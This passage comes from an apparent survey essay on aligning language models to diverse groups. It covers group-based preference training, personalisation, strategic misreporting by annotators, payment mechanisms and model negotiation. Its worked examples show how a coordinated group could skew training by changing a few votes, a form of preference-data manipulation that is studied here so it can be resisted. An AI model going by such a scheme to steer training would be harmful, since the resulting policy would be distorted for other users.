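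When votes follow the Bradley–Terry model, low exploitability also limits each group's distortion to the same factor that NLHF achieves for a whole population. The bound is tighter when members of a group agree. If they all share a favourite and the policy is allowed to give it every time, the group's distortion approaches 1 as data accumulate.

Poorly chosen groups provide no such benefit. If a developer grouped users by birth month, each group would have the same 60–40 split as the population, and with votes by ranking, GLHF would answer A to everyone, as NLHF does. Overlapping groups can also hide a bad result for the population. Suppose three kinds of user are equally common, and all of them value one response at 1 and another at 0. One group contains the first and second kinds, and the other contains the second and third. A policy that gives the good response only to the second kind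 provides half of the best possible utility to each group but only a third to the population, because both groups count the same satisfied users. Adding the whole population as another group solves this problem.

### What the coffee ratings show

Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on a public tasting in which people rated four coffees from 1 to 5. They treated the ratings as utilities, simulated one comparison for each respondent used in training, and measured how well the policies served other respondents. The analysis included 3,369 people and six overlapping groups: everyone, people aged 45 or over, women, people with limited coffee expertise, parents, and people who mainly work from home. In a second study, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six explanations of why the sky is blue while playing sixteen personas. The table gives the average distortion for the worst-served group,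 where 1 means the policy does as well as the best fixed policy for that group.

| Method | Coffee | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with six groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF with one group, everyone | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Uniform random choice | 1.12 | 1.74 |

The fairest comparison is between the two versions of GLHF, which differ only in whether they use the groups, and that difference accounts for most of the improvement over NLHF. Surprisingly, picking a coffee at random served the worst-off group better than NLHF did. NLHF raised average utility but lowered it for several groups whose tastes differed from the majority's. Random choice did much worse on the explanations, partly because two of the six were wrong.

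Six-group GLHF was also slightly better than NLHF for the coffee drinkers as a whole, with a distortion of 0.99 against 1.01, so the groups' gains did not make the overall result worse.

The theory explains little of this success. For the group aged 45 or over, the bound on exploitability at this sample size is above 2, which is uninformative because exploitability can't exceed 1. The distortion theorem gives no bound for the main test, because people in that test always chose the coffee they had rated higher. The gap between GLHF and NLHF persisted when the researchers added noise to the choices, with coffee distortions of 1.09 for GLHF and 1.27 for NLHF at $\beta = 4$.

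The researchers had also explored the coffee data beforehand and picked the groups partly because they disagreed with the population. A developer who names groups without first seeing the data should probably expect smaller gains. Choosing among four coffees is also much easier than choosing among the open-ended answers a language model can give.

### When the model misjudges the user or the user misjudges the answers

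GLHF protects only the groups that someone named before training, and it needs information about who belongs to them when it answers. Brodkey and colleagues point out that models with user accounts can draw on custom instructions, settings and memories of past conversations, which are informative but not always right. In the running example, a user gets a utility of 0 instead of 1 if the model assigns them to the wrong group, so tailoring beats always answering B only if the model is right more than 70% of the time. A model could answer A or C when it is at least 70% sure of the user's group, and B otherwise. But GLHF would not learn to do this from votes by ranking, because in a mixed group the larger side's favourite beats B.

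A developer can avoid naming groups by preparing a small portfolio of policies. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) studies portfolios in which, for every weighting of a list of rewards, at least one policy is nearly the best. The developer must then name the rewards instead of the groups, and someone still has to match each user to a policy.

Tailoring may also work better for some users than others. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) finds that a model adapts more easily to people who put concern for others first than to people who put their own success first. Personalisation improved the answers for both, but a gap remained. The paper says such profiles should be used only with informed, revocable consent. The same requirement seems right for groups, since Gârbacea notes that a system can infer political views or health conditions from seemingly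 harmless preferences.

Offering several samples avoids these problems because users reveal what they want by choosing, but they have to read the samples and choose well. In the running example, Group 2 is better off with the two equilibrium samples than under "always B" only if users pick at random less than about 7% of the time. If users are instead shown one A and one C, they can pick at random up to 60% of the time before "always B" becomes better. Cai and Zheng suggest that a second model could choose on the user's behalf, but they acknowledge that it may make mistakes. It would also need to know the user's preferences, which offering several samples was meant to make unnecessary.

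### Private answers with public effects

The more basic objection is that few answers affect only the person who asks. Advice about a quarrel, for example, also affects the other person in it. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, cite experiments in which flattering advice from a model reduced people's prosocial intentions in such conflicts. A model that learns what each side likes to hear could make both sides more stubborn.

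Their own experiment suggests that personalisation has more limited effects. They had 992 people discuss relationships with a model on five consecutive days, and randomly assigned each person to a model that remembered earlier conversations, one that had their answers to an intake survey, or one that had no personal information. Participants' views of how competent and useful the model was, and how close they felt to it, changed mainly with repeated use, whether or not the model was personalised. Personalisation did affect how people shared information and sought advice. Five days is too short to detect a slow change in values, and the study did not measure how other people in the participants' lives fared.

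Tailored answers might also make models more persuasive, as the paper on value profiles warns. The evidence that Akbulut and colleagues review is mixed. In one study, messages matched to people's psychological profiles were more persuasive. In another, tailoring political arguments to a person's background or initial opinion had a small effect compared with changing the model, its training or its rhetorical strategy.

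The concern about society as a whole is older. *Personalisation within bounds* (2023) warns that personalised models could entrench people's existing views and weaken social cohesion, much as critics say personalised news feeds do. *Position* (2026), which argues for models optimised for well-being, describes the problem as one of incentives, in which a system can satisfy each user while eroding the common ground between them. A group's exploitability or distortion would not reflect this loss, because both measure only what people think of their own answers.

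Defenders reply that a single shared model has the opposite fault. Gârbacea cites a study in which prolonged use of a language model increased the number of essays that stayed neutral on contested questions by nearly 70%. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) analyses a mathematical model of writers who adopt a language model's style while the model keeps learning from their writing. All the models end up with the same style if the updates include no personal feedback, but with such feedback each writer and their model can settle on their own style. Lasting differences of this kind are less welcome in factual beliefs, such as who won an election, than in prose style.

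Gârbacea proposes bounded personalisation, which keeps accuracy and safety the same for everyone and ensures that users still see opposing views. Training has to enforce these bounds, because *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) finds that optimising for individual preferences can make a model less safe. Offering several samples may help expose users to opposing views, since they see answers that other people prefer before choosing their own. They lose this benefit if a second model chooses for them without showing the alternatives.

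The bounds also have to be the same for everyone, so the groups still need to agree on them. OpenAI acknowledges that no single set of behaviours will suit everyone, but argues that a model's defaults and the limits of personalisation should reflect a wide range of views. It asked more than 1,000 people around the world about its models' behaviour and revised its written guidelines in response. When groups disagree about a limit, tailoring cannot resolve the disagreement, and the developer again needs a rule for choosing a single policy.

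## When groups misreport their preferences

Any rule for choosing a single policy depends on what the groups report, so a group that knows the rule may gain by submitting comparisons that don't match its real preferences. Cai and colleagues class this as a multi-player game over how preferences are aggregated. The players are the groups, and a move is a set of comparisons. Each group's payoff is its true expected utility under the policy that training produces. These payoffs don't add up to a constant, so a lie can hurt the other groups more than it helps the group that told it.

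Let $F$ be a training method that turns the groups' reports into a policy. Write $R_g$ for group $g$'s honest report, $R'_g$ for any false one and $R_{-g}$ for what the other groups submit. The method is strategyproof if

$$U_g\big(F(R_g, R_{-g})\big) \;\ge\; U_g\big(F(R'_g, R_{-g})\big)$$

for every group, every false report and everything the others might submit. An honest group then never has to guess what the others will do. The method is $\varepsilon$-strategyproof if a lie can gain at most $\varepsilon$. Population-bounded manipulability, the axiom of Kim and colleagues, limits how over-represented a group can become but doesn't remove its incentive to lie.

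### A small lie in the running example

When the groups bargain honestly from the uniform reference policy, both start at 0.567 and end with B, worth 0.70 to each.

Now group 1 claims to value B at 0.5 instead of 0.7. Its reported starting point falls to $(1 + 0.5 + 0)/3 = 0.5$, so B no longer seems to offer it any gain. If the model answers A with probability $a$ and B otherwise, the reported gains are

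$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Group 1: } & a + 0.5(1-a) - 0.5 = 0.5a,\\
\text{Group 2: } & 0.7(1-a) - 0.567 = 0.133 - 0.7a.
\end{aligned}
$$

Their product is largest at $a = 0.133/1.4 \approx 0.095$, so the model answers A 9.5% of the time and B 90.5%. Group 1's true utility rises to $0.095 + 0.7 \times 0.905 \approx 0.73$, and group 2's falls to $0.7 \times 0.905 \approx 0.63$.

With Bradley–Terry votes at $\beta = 1$, honest members of group 1 choose A over B 57% of the time and B over C 67% of the time. The false report requires 62% on both pairs, so the group only has to change about one vote in twenty on each, which a developer would struggle to tell from noise.

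If group 2 tells the same lie, no policy seems to improve on the reference for both groups, and it stays in place:

| | Group 2 honest | Group 2 reports B at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 honest | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.63, 0.73 |
| Group 1 reports B at 0.5 | 0.73, 0.63 | 0.57, 0.57 |

This is a game of chicken, since each group wants to lie if the other is honest but not if the other lies. Group 1 can also misreport by too much even if group 2 is honest. Reporting 0.31 would raise its utility to 0.76, but if it reports 0.29, a mixture of A and C appears better for both groups than B. The model then answers A 43% of the time and C 57%, and group 1 gets a utility of only 0.43.

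The misreport that helps a group depends on the rule. Under the max-min rule, group 1 gets even more, 0.75, by reporting B at 0.5. If the developer adds the two groups' rewards with equal weight, that report changes nothing, but group 1 can move the policy from B to A by tripling all its reported rewards. Its members only have to vote more consistently to do this, for instance by choosing A over C 95% of the time instead of 73%. The Nash rule is scale-invariant, so this kind of exaggeration doesn't affect its result.

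### What one annotator can do

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies annotators whose rewards are weighted sums of known features, and who can vote according to any false set of weights. The paper shows that two pluralistic methods, MaxMin-RLHF and the version of multi-party RLHF that maximises total welfare, are not strategyproof.

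Their example for the second method has two annotators and two features. Response $x$ contains 0.5 units of each feature, and response $y$ contains 0.75 units of the first and none of the second. Annotator 1 values only the first feature and annotator 2 only the second, so $x$ has a total value of 1 and $y$ of 0.75. If annotator 1 pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, the reported total for $x$ drops to 0.5, while $y$ stays at 0.75 and wins. The misreport raises the value annotator 1 actually receives from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers annotator 2's from 0.5 to 0.

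A single liar can also ruin the outcome for almost everyone. Suppose all the other annotators like one response, while a second response has a little of something annotator 1 likes and a lot of a feature nobody cares about. If annotator 1 claims to value that feature as strongly as the model permits, the second response is chosen and total welfare falls to almost zero. However, this example relies on the honest annotators having weak preferences. With $k$ annotators, each honest preference is only $1/(k-1)$ as strong as the maximum. If the honest annotators felt as strongly as annotator 1 pretends to, their preferences would easily outweigh annotator 1's false report.

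### The welfare cost of honesty

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem of the 1970s concerns voting rules that always pick a single winner and can select at least three different options. If such a rule is strategyproof, meaning that no voter can ever gain by misreporting their preferences, it must be a dictatorship, which always picks the same voter's favourite.

Kleine Buening and colleagues apply this to training. They turn any set of rankings into a set of rewards, in which each annotator values their favourite response at 1, their second choice at almost 1 and everything else at almost 0. A strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule, so it would always have to pick the favourite of one annotator, the dictator. Suppose there are $k$ annotators, and all the others like the dictator's second choice best and the dictator's favourite least. The dictator's favourite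 has a total value of about 1, while the second choice has a total value of about $k$. In the worst case, a strategyproof method achieves only $1/k$ of the best possible welfare, and average utility falls short by at least $(k-1)/k$, however much data there is.

For policies that randomise, they rely on a later theorem by Gibbard, which they summarise as allowing only mixtures of dictatorships and "duples" (rules that choose between two fixed options). In their hard case, every annotator has a different favourite but the same second choice, which such mixtures almost never select. But Gibbard's theorem also allows a rule that draws one person at random and picks between that person's top two responses by coin toss. Nobody can gain by lying under this rule, and it selects the shared second choice half the time. If the shared response is everyone's third choice instead, the rule does as badly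 as the bound requires, so the bound probably still holds, but the proof needs another step.

These are worst cases. In the running example, strategyproof rules lose less:

| Rule | Can a lie pay? | A, B, C | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash bargaining, both honest | Yes | 0%, 100%, 0% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Nash bargaining, group 1 reports B at 0.5 | Yes | 10%, 90%, 0% | 0.73 | 0.63 |
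| A random person picks from all three | No | 60%, 0%, 40% | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| A random person picks from a random pair | No | 40%, 33%, 27% | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| The majority picks from a random pair | No | 67%, 33%, 0% | 0.90 | 0.23 |

Group 2 does better under bargaining, even when it is cheated, than under any of the three strategyproof rules. A developer who expects only modest lies may therefore do better to use bargaining and tolerate them.

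The theorems also assume that people could have any preferences over the outcomes. In the linear, two-option setting of Wojtowicz and colleagues, holding a separate vote on each choice is strategyproof, provided that extra support for an option never lowers its chances, because a false vote can only push that one decision away from what the voter wants. They prove that even ordinary RLHF is a rule of this kind if annotators are perfectly consistent and the training questions match those the model will face.

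Kim and colleagues find that a bloc can manipulate RLHF by ranking its main rival last. This is compatible with the result above because their version selects one winner from three responses, so votes about one pair affect the outcome of another. In the two-option setting, the trained model instead randomises in line with the votes on each question. But votes don't measure how much people care, and Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the welfare lost by random dictatorship therefore has no upper limit.

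### Taking the median

The theorem leaves room for methods that are only approximately strategyproof or that restrict the problem, and Kleine Buening and colleagues propose one that does both. It has four steps:

1. Fit a separate set of feature weights to each annotator's comparisons.
2. Build a confidence set around each fit.
3. Take the median across annotators, one feature at a time, for every combination of weights in the confidence sets.
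4. Score each policy by the lowest value that any of these medians gives it, and select the policy with the highest score.

Using the median of annotators' ratings discourages exaggeration. An annotator whose true rating is above the median can't raise the median by reporting an even higher number, though doing so would raise an average. Reporting a number below the median can only move it away from their true rating.

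When there are many features, this argument works only if the model can adjust each one independently, which is a strong assumption. Under that assumption and with perfect information, the method amounts to a majority vote on whether each feature is good or bad. The assumption may hold roughly for tone and length, but it fails for responses A, B and C in the running example, because giving one response more often means giving the others less often.

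With $d$ features and $n$ comparisons from each of $k$ annotators, the guarantees are, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\text{gain from lying} \lesssim \kappa\sqrt{\frac dn}, \qquad \text{welfare lost} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac dk} + \kappa^* k\sqrt{\frac dn}.$$

The factor $\kappa$ is large when an annotator's comparisons give little information about some policy that a false report could bring about, while $\kappa^*$ depends only on how informative they are about the best policy. Annotators can still gain slightly by lying, because estimation error may flip the sign of a median. They may therefore overstate their views to guard against such errors, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the welfare bound still holds when they do.

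The welfare bound requires a lot of data. With 100 annotators and 10 features, the first term is 0.32, and bringing the second below $\kappa^*$ takes 100,000 comparisons from each annotator. The first term also assumes that the median approaches the average as annotators are added, which happens if preferences are spread symmetrically but not if they are skewed. In the running example, the median person prefers A to B by 0.3, but the average preference favors B by 0.1. If the choice were only between A and B, the method would select A no matter how many annotators took part. The evidence for the method is theoretical and includes no test on a language model.

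### Charging for influence

Payments can make honesty optimal without sacrificing welfare. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider several clients, such as hospitals in a city, who share the cost of fine-tuning one model. Each client reports its size and a reward model, and the provider maximises the size-weighted sum of rewards minus a penalty for moving away from the initial model. Without payments, a client that values every response, but not all equally, can always gain by understating how much it values its least favourite.

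Their remedy extends the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism from auction theory, which charges each group for the loss its presence causes the others. Let $W_{-g}$ be the training objective without group $g$'s own reward, $\pi_{-g}$ the policy that training would produce if $g$ were absent, and $\pi$ the actual policy. Group $g$ pays

$$p_g = W_{-g}(\pi_{-g}) - W_{-g}(\pi).$$

After paying, the group is left with its own value plus $W_{-g}(\pi)$, minus a term it can't influence. The first two terms add up to the total welfare the provider is trying to maximise, so the group wants the provider to know its true preferences.

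In the running example with weights 0.6 and 0.4 and a negligible penalty, the model answers B if both groups report honestly. Group 1 gets a weighted value of 0.42. Without group 1, the model would answer C, which is worth 0.40 to group 2, compared with 0.28 for B. Group 1 therefore pays the difference of 0.12 and keeps 0.30. If group 1 instead reports a value of 0.5 for B, the model answers A. Group 1's value rises to 0.60, but group 2 gets nothing, so group 1 pays 0.40 and keeps 0.20.

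Sun and colleagues show that for common penalties, including KL, every other payment rule that ensures honesty differs from this one only by a charge that doesn't depend on the group's own report. Computing the payments exactly takes one extra training run per group, so they suggest reusing saved checkpoints or stopping the extra runs early. If the provider observes each reward with an error of at most $\varepsilon$, a group with $w$ members can gain at most $2w\varepsilon$ by misreporting its rewards. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) bases similar payments on comparisons, so participants don't have to report numbers.

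An experiment with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 tested payments meant to deter misreporting. Its two simulated groups cared about harmlessness and humour respectively in one setting, and about the faithfulness and quality of summaries in the other. Without the payments, a group could raise its valuation of the chosen model by inflating its size or exaggerating its difference from the other group. The payments cancelled this gain. The experiment chose from a small set of blended models and involved no real people, so it shows that misreporting could benefit a group, but not whether real groups misreport.

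Payments work better for hospitals that share a bill than for citizens who disagree about abortion, because they assume that each group can express its utility in money. They also give more influence to groups that can afford to pay, and they only work when the objective is a sum. Sun and colleagues note that their construction doesn't apply to Nash welfare or MaxMin-RLHF, so it can't fix the bargaining example.

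### Rewarding accurate annotators

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, use influence as the reward instead of money. In each round, annotator $i$ reports a probability $q_i$ that one response is better than another. The developer later observes an outcome $o$, equal to 1 if it was better and 0 if not, and updates the annotator's weight:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i\,\big(1 - \alpha\,(q_i - o)^2\big).$$

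Someone who believes the probability is 0.6 expects a squared error of 0.24 from reporting 0.6 and 0.40 from reporting 1. Honest reporting therefore maximises an annotator's expected weight, but this depends on the exact form of the weight update. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) proves that the standard exponential update, which multiplies each weight by $e^{-\eta(q_i-o)^2}$, can reward exaggeration.

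With $N$ annotators and $T$ rounds, the average squared error exceeds that of the best annotator by at most $3\sqrt{\ln N/(2T)}$. For five annotators and 100 weekly rounds, this bound is 0.27, which is too large to be a useful guarantee because always reporting 50% has an error of only 0.25. In the 2024 simulations, the rule shifted weight to the more accurate annotators, but both the preferences and the outcomes were randomly generated.

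The larger problem is choosing the outcome $o$, because no measurement can determine whether A is better than C. The 2026 paper concentrates on questions with checkable answers, such as whether a road was congested, which pavement sensors can later confirm. If the developer used the choices of random users as the outcome, an annotator from group 1 who always backs A would have an expected error of 0.4, and one from group 2 who always backs C would have 0.6. The rule would gradually remove the minority's influence because it is outnumbered.

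The 2024 model also assumes that annotators want weight for its own sake. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that people who lie to a training process presumably care about the resulting policy. Using the median doesn't lead to truthful reports in the 2024 model, because annotators each want their own report to be selected and all converge on the same number. If they care about the policy instead, using the median discourages lying.

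### Do annotators manipulate training?

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes annotators as strategic once they understand the aggregation rule, a demanding condition. To lie well in the bargaining example, group 1 has to know the rule, the reference policy and group 2's report, and a misjudgement of 0.02 can turn a gain into a large loss. Its members also have to coordinate, because raising the group's rate of choosing A over B from 57% to 62% takes at least 11% of them, even if they choose A every time. Annotators who judge isolated pairs for a contractor usually have neither the information nor the contacts to do this. Cruder lies need less information and coordination, since a bloc can rank its main rival last without calculating anything.

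There is evidence that annotators misreport, but for other reasons. Hao and Duan cite research in which many workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, gave false answers to screening questions to qualify for better-paid work. The same motive could distort preference data if developers judge annotators by their agreement with one another. Hao and Duan prove that a common method of estimating annotators' reliability this way rewards siding with the majority, which gives people with minority views a reason to hide them.

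*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators' answers often express no real preference. Annotators without a stable preference have little reason to lie strategically, so careless answers are probably a bigger problem than manipulation in their data.

Feedback from the public is more exposed to manipulation, since users of a product can organise and choose which answers to rate. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that most work on annotators' incentives assumes contracted professionals. It proposes checking unvetted users by showing them answers from two models, one known to be better, and giving more weight to users who prefer the better model's answers. This should catch careless users, but an organised group could answer the checks honestly and lie only on the prompts it cares about. None of these papers documents a group steering a deployed model this way,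 but that is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a change of one vote in twenty would be hard to detect.

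## Training and testing models by negotiation

Bargaining rules, votes and payments are all ways to choose from a list of options, using some record of how each group values them. In a negotiation, the parties can also propose options that aren't on the list and show what matters to them as they go. Researchers have used negotiation to settle conflicts between objectives during training, to generate dialogues for a model to learn from, and to test how well models bargain on behalf of others.

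### Letting one objective lose for a while

Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compromise*, treat each reward, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, as a player that negotiates over every training update. They argue that adding rewards with fixed weights can leave training stuck at a mediocre policy, because reaching a better policy would require one objective to get worse for a while. Their method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus (PLC), allows such a loss if the other objectives gain enough.

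For each token the model writes, let $A^k$ be the advantage for objective $k$, meaning how much better the token turned out for that objective than expected. With weights $w_j$, the gain of the other objectives is

$$G^{-k} = \sum_{j\ne k}\frac{w_j}{\lVert w_{-k}\rVert}\,A^j,$$

where $\lVert w_{-k}\rVert$ is the length of the vector of their weights. The update then uses the combined advantage

$$\sum_k w_k\,m^k A^k, \qquad m^k = \begin{cases} 2\,\sigma(-G^{-k}/s) & \text{if } A^k<0 \text{ and } G^{-k}\ge 0,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

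If the others gain a lot, $m^k$ is close to zero and the loss of objective $k$ hardly counts. The number $s$ sets how sharply the others' gains reduce $m^k$. When $s$ is very large, every $m^k$ is close to 1 and the rule becomes fixed weighting.

In the running example, a small $s$ can leave both groups worse off. Suppose the two rewards are the groups' utilities, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, and the policy almost always answers B. Trying A then has an advantage of 0.3 for group 1 and −0.7 for group 2. Under fixed weighting, A's combined advantage is $0.6\times0.3-0.4\times0.7=-0.10$, so A becomes less common. With $s=0.05$, only 0.5% of group 2's loss counts, so A's combined advantage is +0.18 and A becomes more common. C becomes more common in the same way, at group 1's expense. Without a KL penalty, training settles at 60% A and 40% C, the same as random dictatorship, and both groups do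 worse than under B. With $s=0.5$ the policy stays at B, but the problem returns if all the utilities are multiplied by ten.

Tan and colleagues prove that PLC keeps moving at a policy where the weighted gradients of the winning and losing objectives cancel. But these gradients also cancel at the best policy, and the proof that moving on improves the policy assumes that the weighted total curves upwards in the winners' direction. They also prove that the PLC update eventually becomes arbitrarily small, at a point where sacrificing one objective would gain the others little. This result assumes that the advantages fade near the optimum, but they don't for a policy that keeps mixing A and C, since each answer always helps one group and hurts the other. The researchers acknowledge that the leniency could last too long and suggest phasing it out on a schedule, which in the running example would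 return the policy to B.

The main test of PLC used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained for helpfulness and harmlessness, with DeepSeek-V3.2 scoring its answers from 0 to 10. PLC averaged 7.49, compared with 7.03 for a method that looks for updates that help every objective and 6.18 for one that blends separately trained models. However, a model trained on only one of the two rewards averaged 7.13, which suggests that the objectives barely conflicted.

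To compare the method directly with fixed weighting, the researchers switched off the leniency, and the rewards levelled off at lower values during training. Their test of different values of $s$ gave less clear results. For humour and helpfulness, the two rewards added up to 2.68 at $s=0.01$ and 1.77 at $s=5$, where the method is close to fixed weighting. But they added up to only 1.66 at $s=0.5$, the value in the paper's list of settings, so some of these differences are probably noise. The players were qualities of an answer, such as humour and helpfulness, and no group of people took part.

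### Two personas and one reward

*Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on its own negotiations. Gemini 3 Pro wrote 1,100 dilemmas, which range from who should get a hospital's last ventilator to what to do about a coworker who takes credit for shared ideas. It also wrote 25 pairs of opposed personas, such as one that always wants the cheapest option and one that wants premium resources. Two copies of Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, take one persona each and negotiate for up to seven rounds.

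After each round, GPT-4o-mini judges whether the copies have agreed on a concrete plan. If they have, the first copy writes up the plan and GPT-4o-mini scores it from 0 to 5. If they never agree, the reward is zero. The model produces eight dialogues per dilemma, and training makes a dialogue more likely if its reward is above the average of the eight. The updates apply only to the dialogue, not the final write-up, so that the model learns to negotiate rather than summarise.

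The score measures "Collective Agency", the researchers' own alignment objective, which combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. It doesn't measure how well the plan serves either persona, so a copy loses no reward by abandoning its persona's demands. During training, the share of test dialogues that ended in agreement rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average dialogue shortened from 2.3 rounds to 1.9. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that faster agreement may mean the copies compromise too early.

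GPT-5.2 judged the models' answers to 100 new dilemmas and 100 open-ended questions. It compared the negotiation-trained model with the original model and with one trained for Collective Agency without negotiation. A win counted only if GPT-5.2 chose the same answer when the order of the two answers was swapped.

| Comparison | Conflict resolution | Collective Agency, dilemmas | Collective Agency, open questions |
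|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation-trained against original | 63% | 62% | 63% |
| Negotiation-trained against solo-trained | 73% | 51% | 40% |
| Solo-trained against original | 42% | 58% | 69% |

The model got better at resolving conflicts when its training included negotiation and worse when it didn't. But the parts of the method weren't tested separately, so practice on dilemmas may explain some of the gain.

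No people rated the answers, and the two AI judges agreed only weakly. When GPT-5.2 rescored 100 of the plans, its scores correlated at 0.24 with GPT-4o-mini's, while two runs of GPT-5.2 correlated at 0.93 with each other. The researchers argue that training needs only the right ranking, and that GPT-5.2's average score rises with GPT-4o-mini's. But training compares individual dialogues, and with such a low correlation the two judges would often disagree about which of two is better.

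One of the dilemmas also shows that the preferred answer may not resolve the conflict. A therapist's client confesses to a crime for which someone else is in prison. The trained model suggests guiding the client to come forward voluntarily, and GPT-5.2 preferred this to the original model's plan for an anonymous disclosure. The trained model's suggestion respects both confidentiality and justice only if the client agrees. If the client refuses, the therapist must still choose between them.

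### Compromises that never reach a vote

Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, gives each group an explicit payoff, which makes it possible to check who gains. Three copies of a model each represent one group, with instructions to get it the best payoff. One representative publicly requests a plan, another chooses the only plan that goes to a vote, and all three vote. Unless all three vote yes, every group gets its fallback payoff. One of the games had these payoffs (the last column multiplies the three groups' gains over the fallback, as in the Nash bargaining solution):

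| Plan | Proposer's group | Requesting group | Third group | Groups that gain | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1, requested | 51 | 58 | 60 | 3 | 2,880 |
| P2, offered | 77 | 33 | 71 | 2 | none, one group loses |
| P3, fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| P4 | 57 | 47 | 50 | 3 | 640 |

The proposer offered P2, the second representative vetoed it, and everyone received the fallback. Offering P2 was a mistake even from a selfish point of view, because P4 would have given the proposer's group 57 instead of 41, and the others would have had reason to accept it.

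Ali ran 60 such games with Qwen3-Next-80B, an open model. In each game, two copies of the proposer saw the same payoffs, request and reminder that the plan needed three votes, but only one copy saw how many groups would gain under each plan. With these counts, 31 of the 60 games ended in an agreement that benefited everyone, compared with 6 without them. The increase is 42 percentage points (95% interval 19 to 59).

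That is a large effect for a number the model could have worked out from the payoffs it already had. But two of the four plans in every game benefited everyone, so picking a plan at random would have offered a mutual gain half the time. The model did about as well as chance with the counts and much worse without them. If it had always offered the requested plan, it would have put a mutual gain to the vote in all 60 games.

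The voters made no such mistakes in either version of the games. They approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the group that stood to lose vetoed each of the other 83. Vetoes keep every group at or above its fallback, but they can't add a better plan to the vote.

An earlier experiment used GPT-4.1 to compare majority rule with unanimity in 12 games where the groups' interests conflicted. Each game ran under each rule once with the other representatives' messages and once without. Under majority rule, the representatives passed 15 of 24 offers, and all 15 left one group below its fallback, which is the same problem that pooled preferences have. Unanimity mostly produced deadlock, with only two offers passing, though both benefited everyone. Each game had one compromise that would have helped everyone, but under unanimity the other representatives made 24 counteroffers and never proposed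 it.

### How close negotiated deals come to the bargain

In the game above, P1 has the largest product of gains of any single plan. If the groups could agree on a lottery, the Nash bargain would be about 80% P1 and 20% P2. The counts are the same for P1 and P4, so they don't steer the proposer towards this solution. Of the 31 mutual gains with counts, 17 were the requested plan and 14 were the other compromise, which gave the proposer's group a larger gain.

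Stronger models do better at finding joint gains between two parties. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had pairs negotiate a job offer with several terms, and measured each pair's total gain as a share of the largest possible total. Two copies of GPT-5 reached 96%, 23 pairs of trained business students reached 87%, and two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 75%. Prompts that made the models track the other side's preferences and plan ahead raised the Gemini pair's share to 86%. The total doesn't depend on how the two sides divide it, so a high share doesn't show that a pair reached the Nash solution.

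*From Chats to Markets* (2026) measures both the efficiency of deals and how they divide the gain. Across its 160 buying and selling tasks, models reached agreement easily, but the deals were seldom good. Claude's deals were on or near the efficient frontier in 21% of tasks and GPT-5.4's in 15%. For each model, only about 8% of deals were both this efficient and fair, counting a deal as fair if its Nash product was at least 80% of the maximum. This standard is lenient because, on the frontier, it allows one side to take up to 72% of the gain.

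Models don't always protect the side they represent, either. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), 15% of the contracts that models negotiated left a party worse off than no deal would have. Ali's voters probably avoided this because they saw their own payoff next to the fallback, whereas parties to a contract have to work out what its terms are worth.

These tests can measure how far an outcome is from the bargaining solution only because the researchers wrote down the payoffs. A developer who knew the payoffs could compute the solution directly and skip the negotiation. Negotiation is most useful when nobody knows the payoffs, but then it is hard to tell whether the outcome is good. In Learning to Negotiate, for example, the personas have no payoffs, so no one can measure how close their plans come to the bargaining solution.

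### Mediation between real people

The best evidence from real people comes from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that predates this work. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In groups of about five, people privately wrote their opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The Schulze voting method then combined the predicted rankings. Members ranked the best drafts, criticised the winner and ranked a revised set.

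Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were other participants with some training and a bonus for winning, not professionals. Deliberation also brought people's views closer together. The majority's lead over the minority within a group grew by about eight percentage points, and in the first set of groups, the proportion that agreed unanimously rose from 23% to 39%. People who only read and rated each other's opinions showed no such change.

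The minority made up 29% of a group on average, and the first statements gave its views a weight of 0.29. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36. The voting rule alone doesn't explain the increase, because the Schulze method always selects a Condorcet winner if there is one, such as A in the running example. The machine can give the minority's views more weight by writing a new statement in response to the minority's objections.

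A virtual citizens' assembly of 200 demographically representative people gave similar results. Opinions shifted in a common direction on five of nine questions, including prisons and asylum policy, but not on Brexit. The method seems to work less well where views are most entrenched, although nine questions are too few to be sure.

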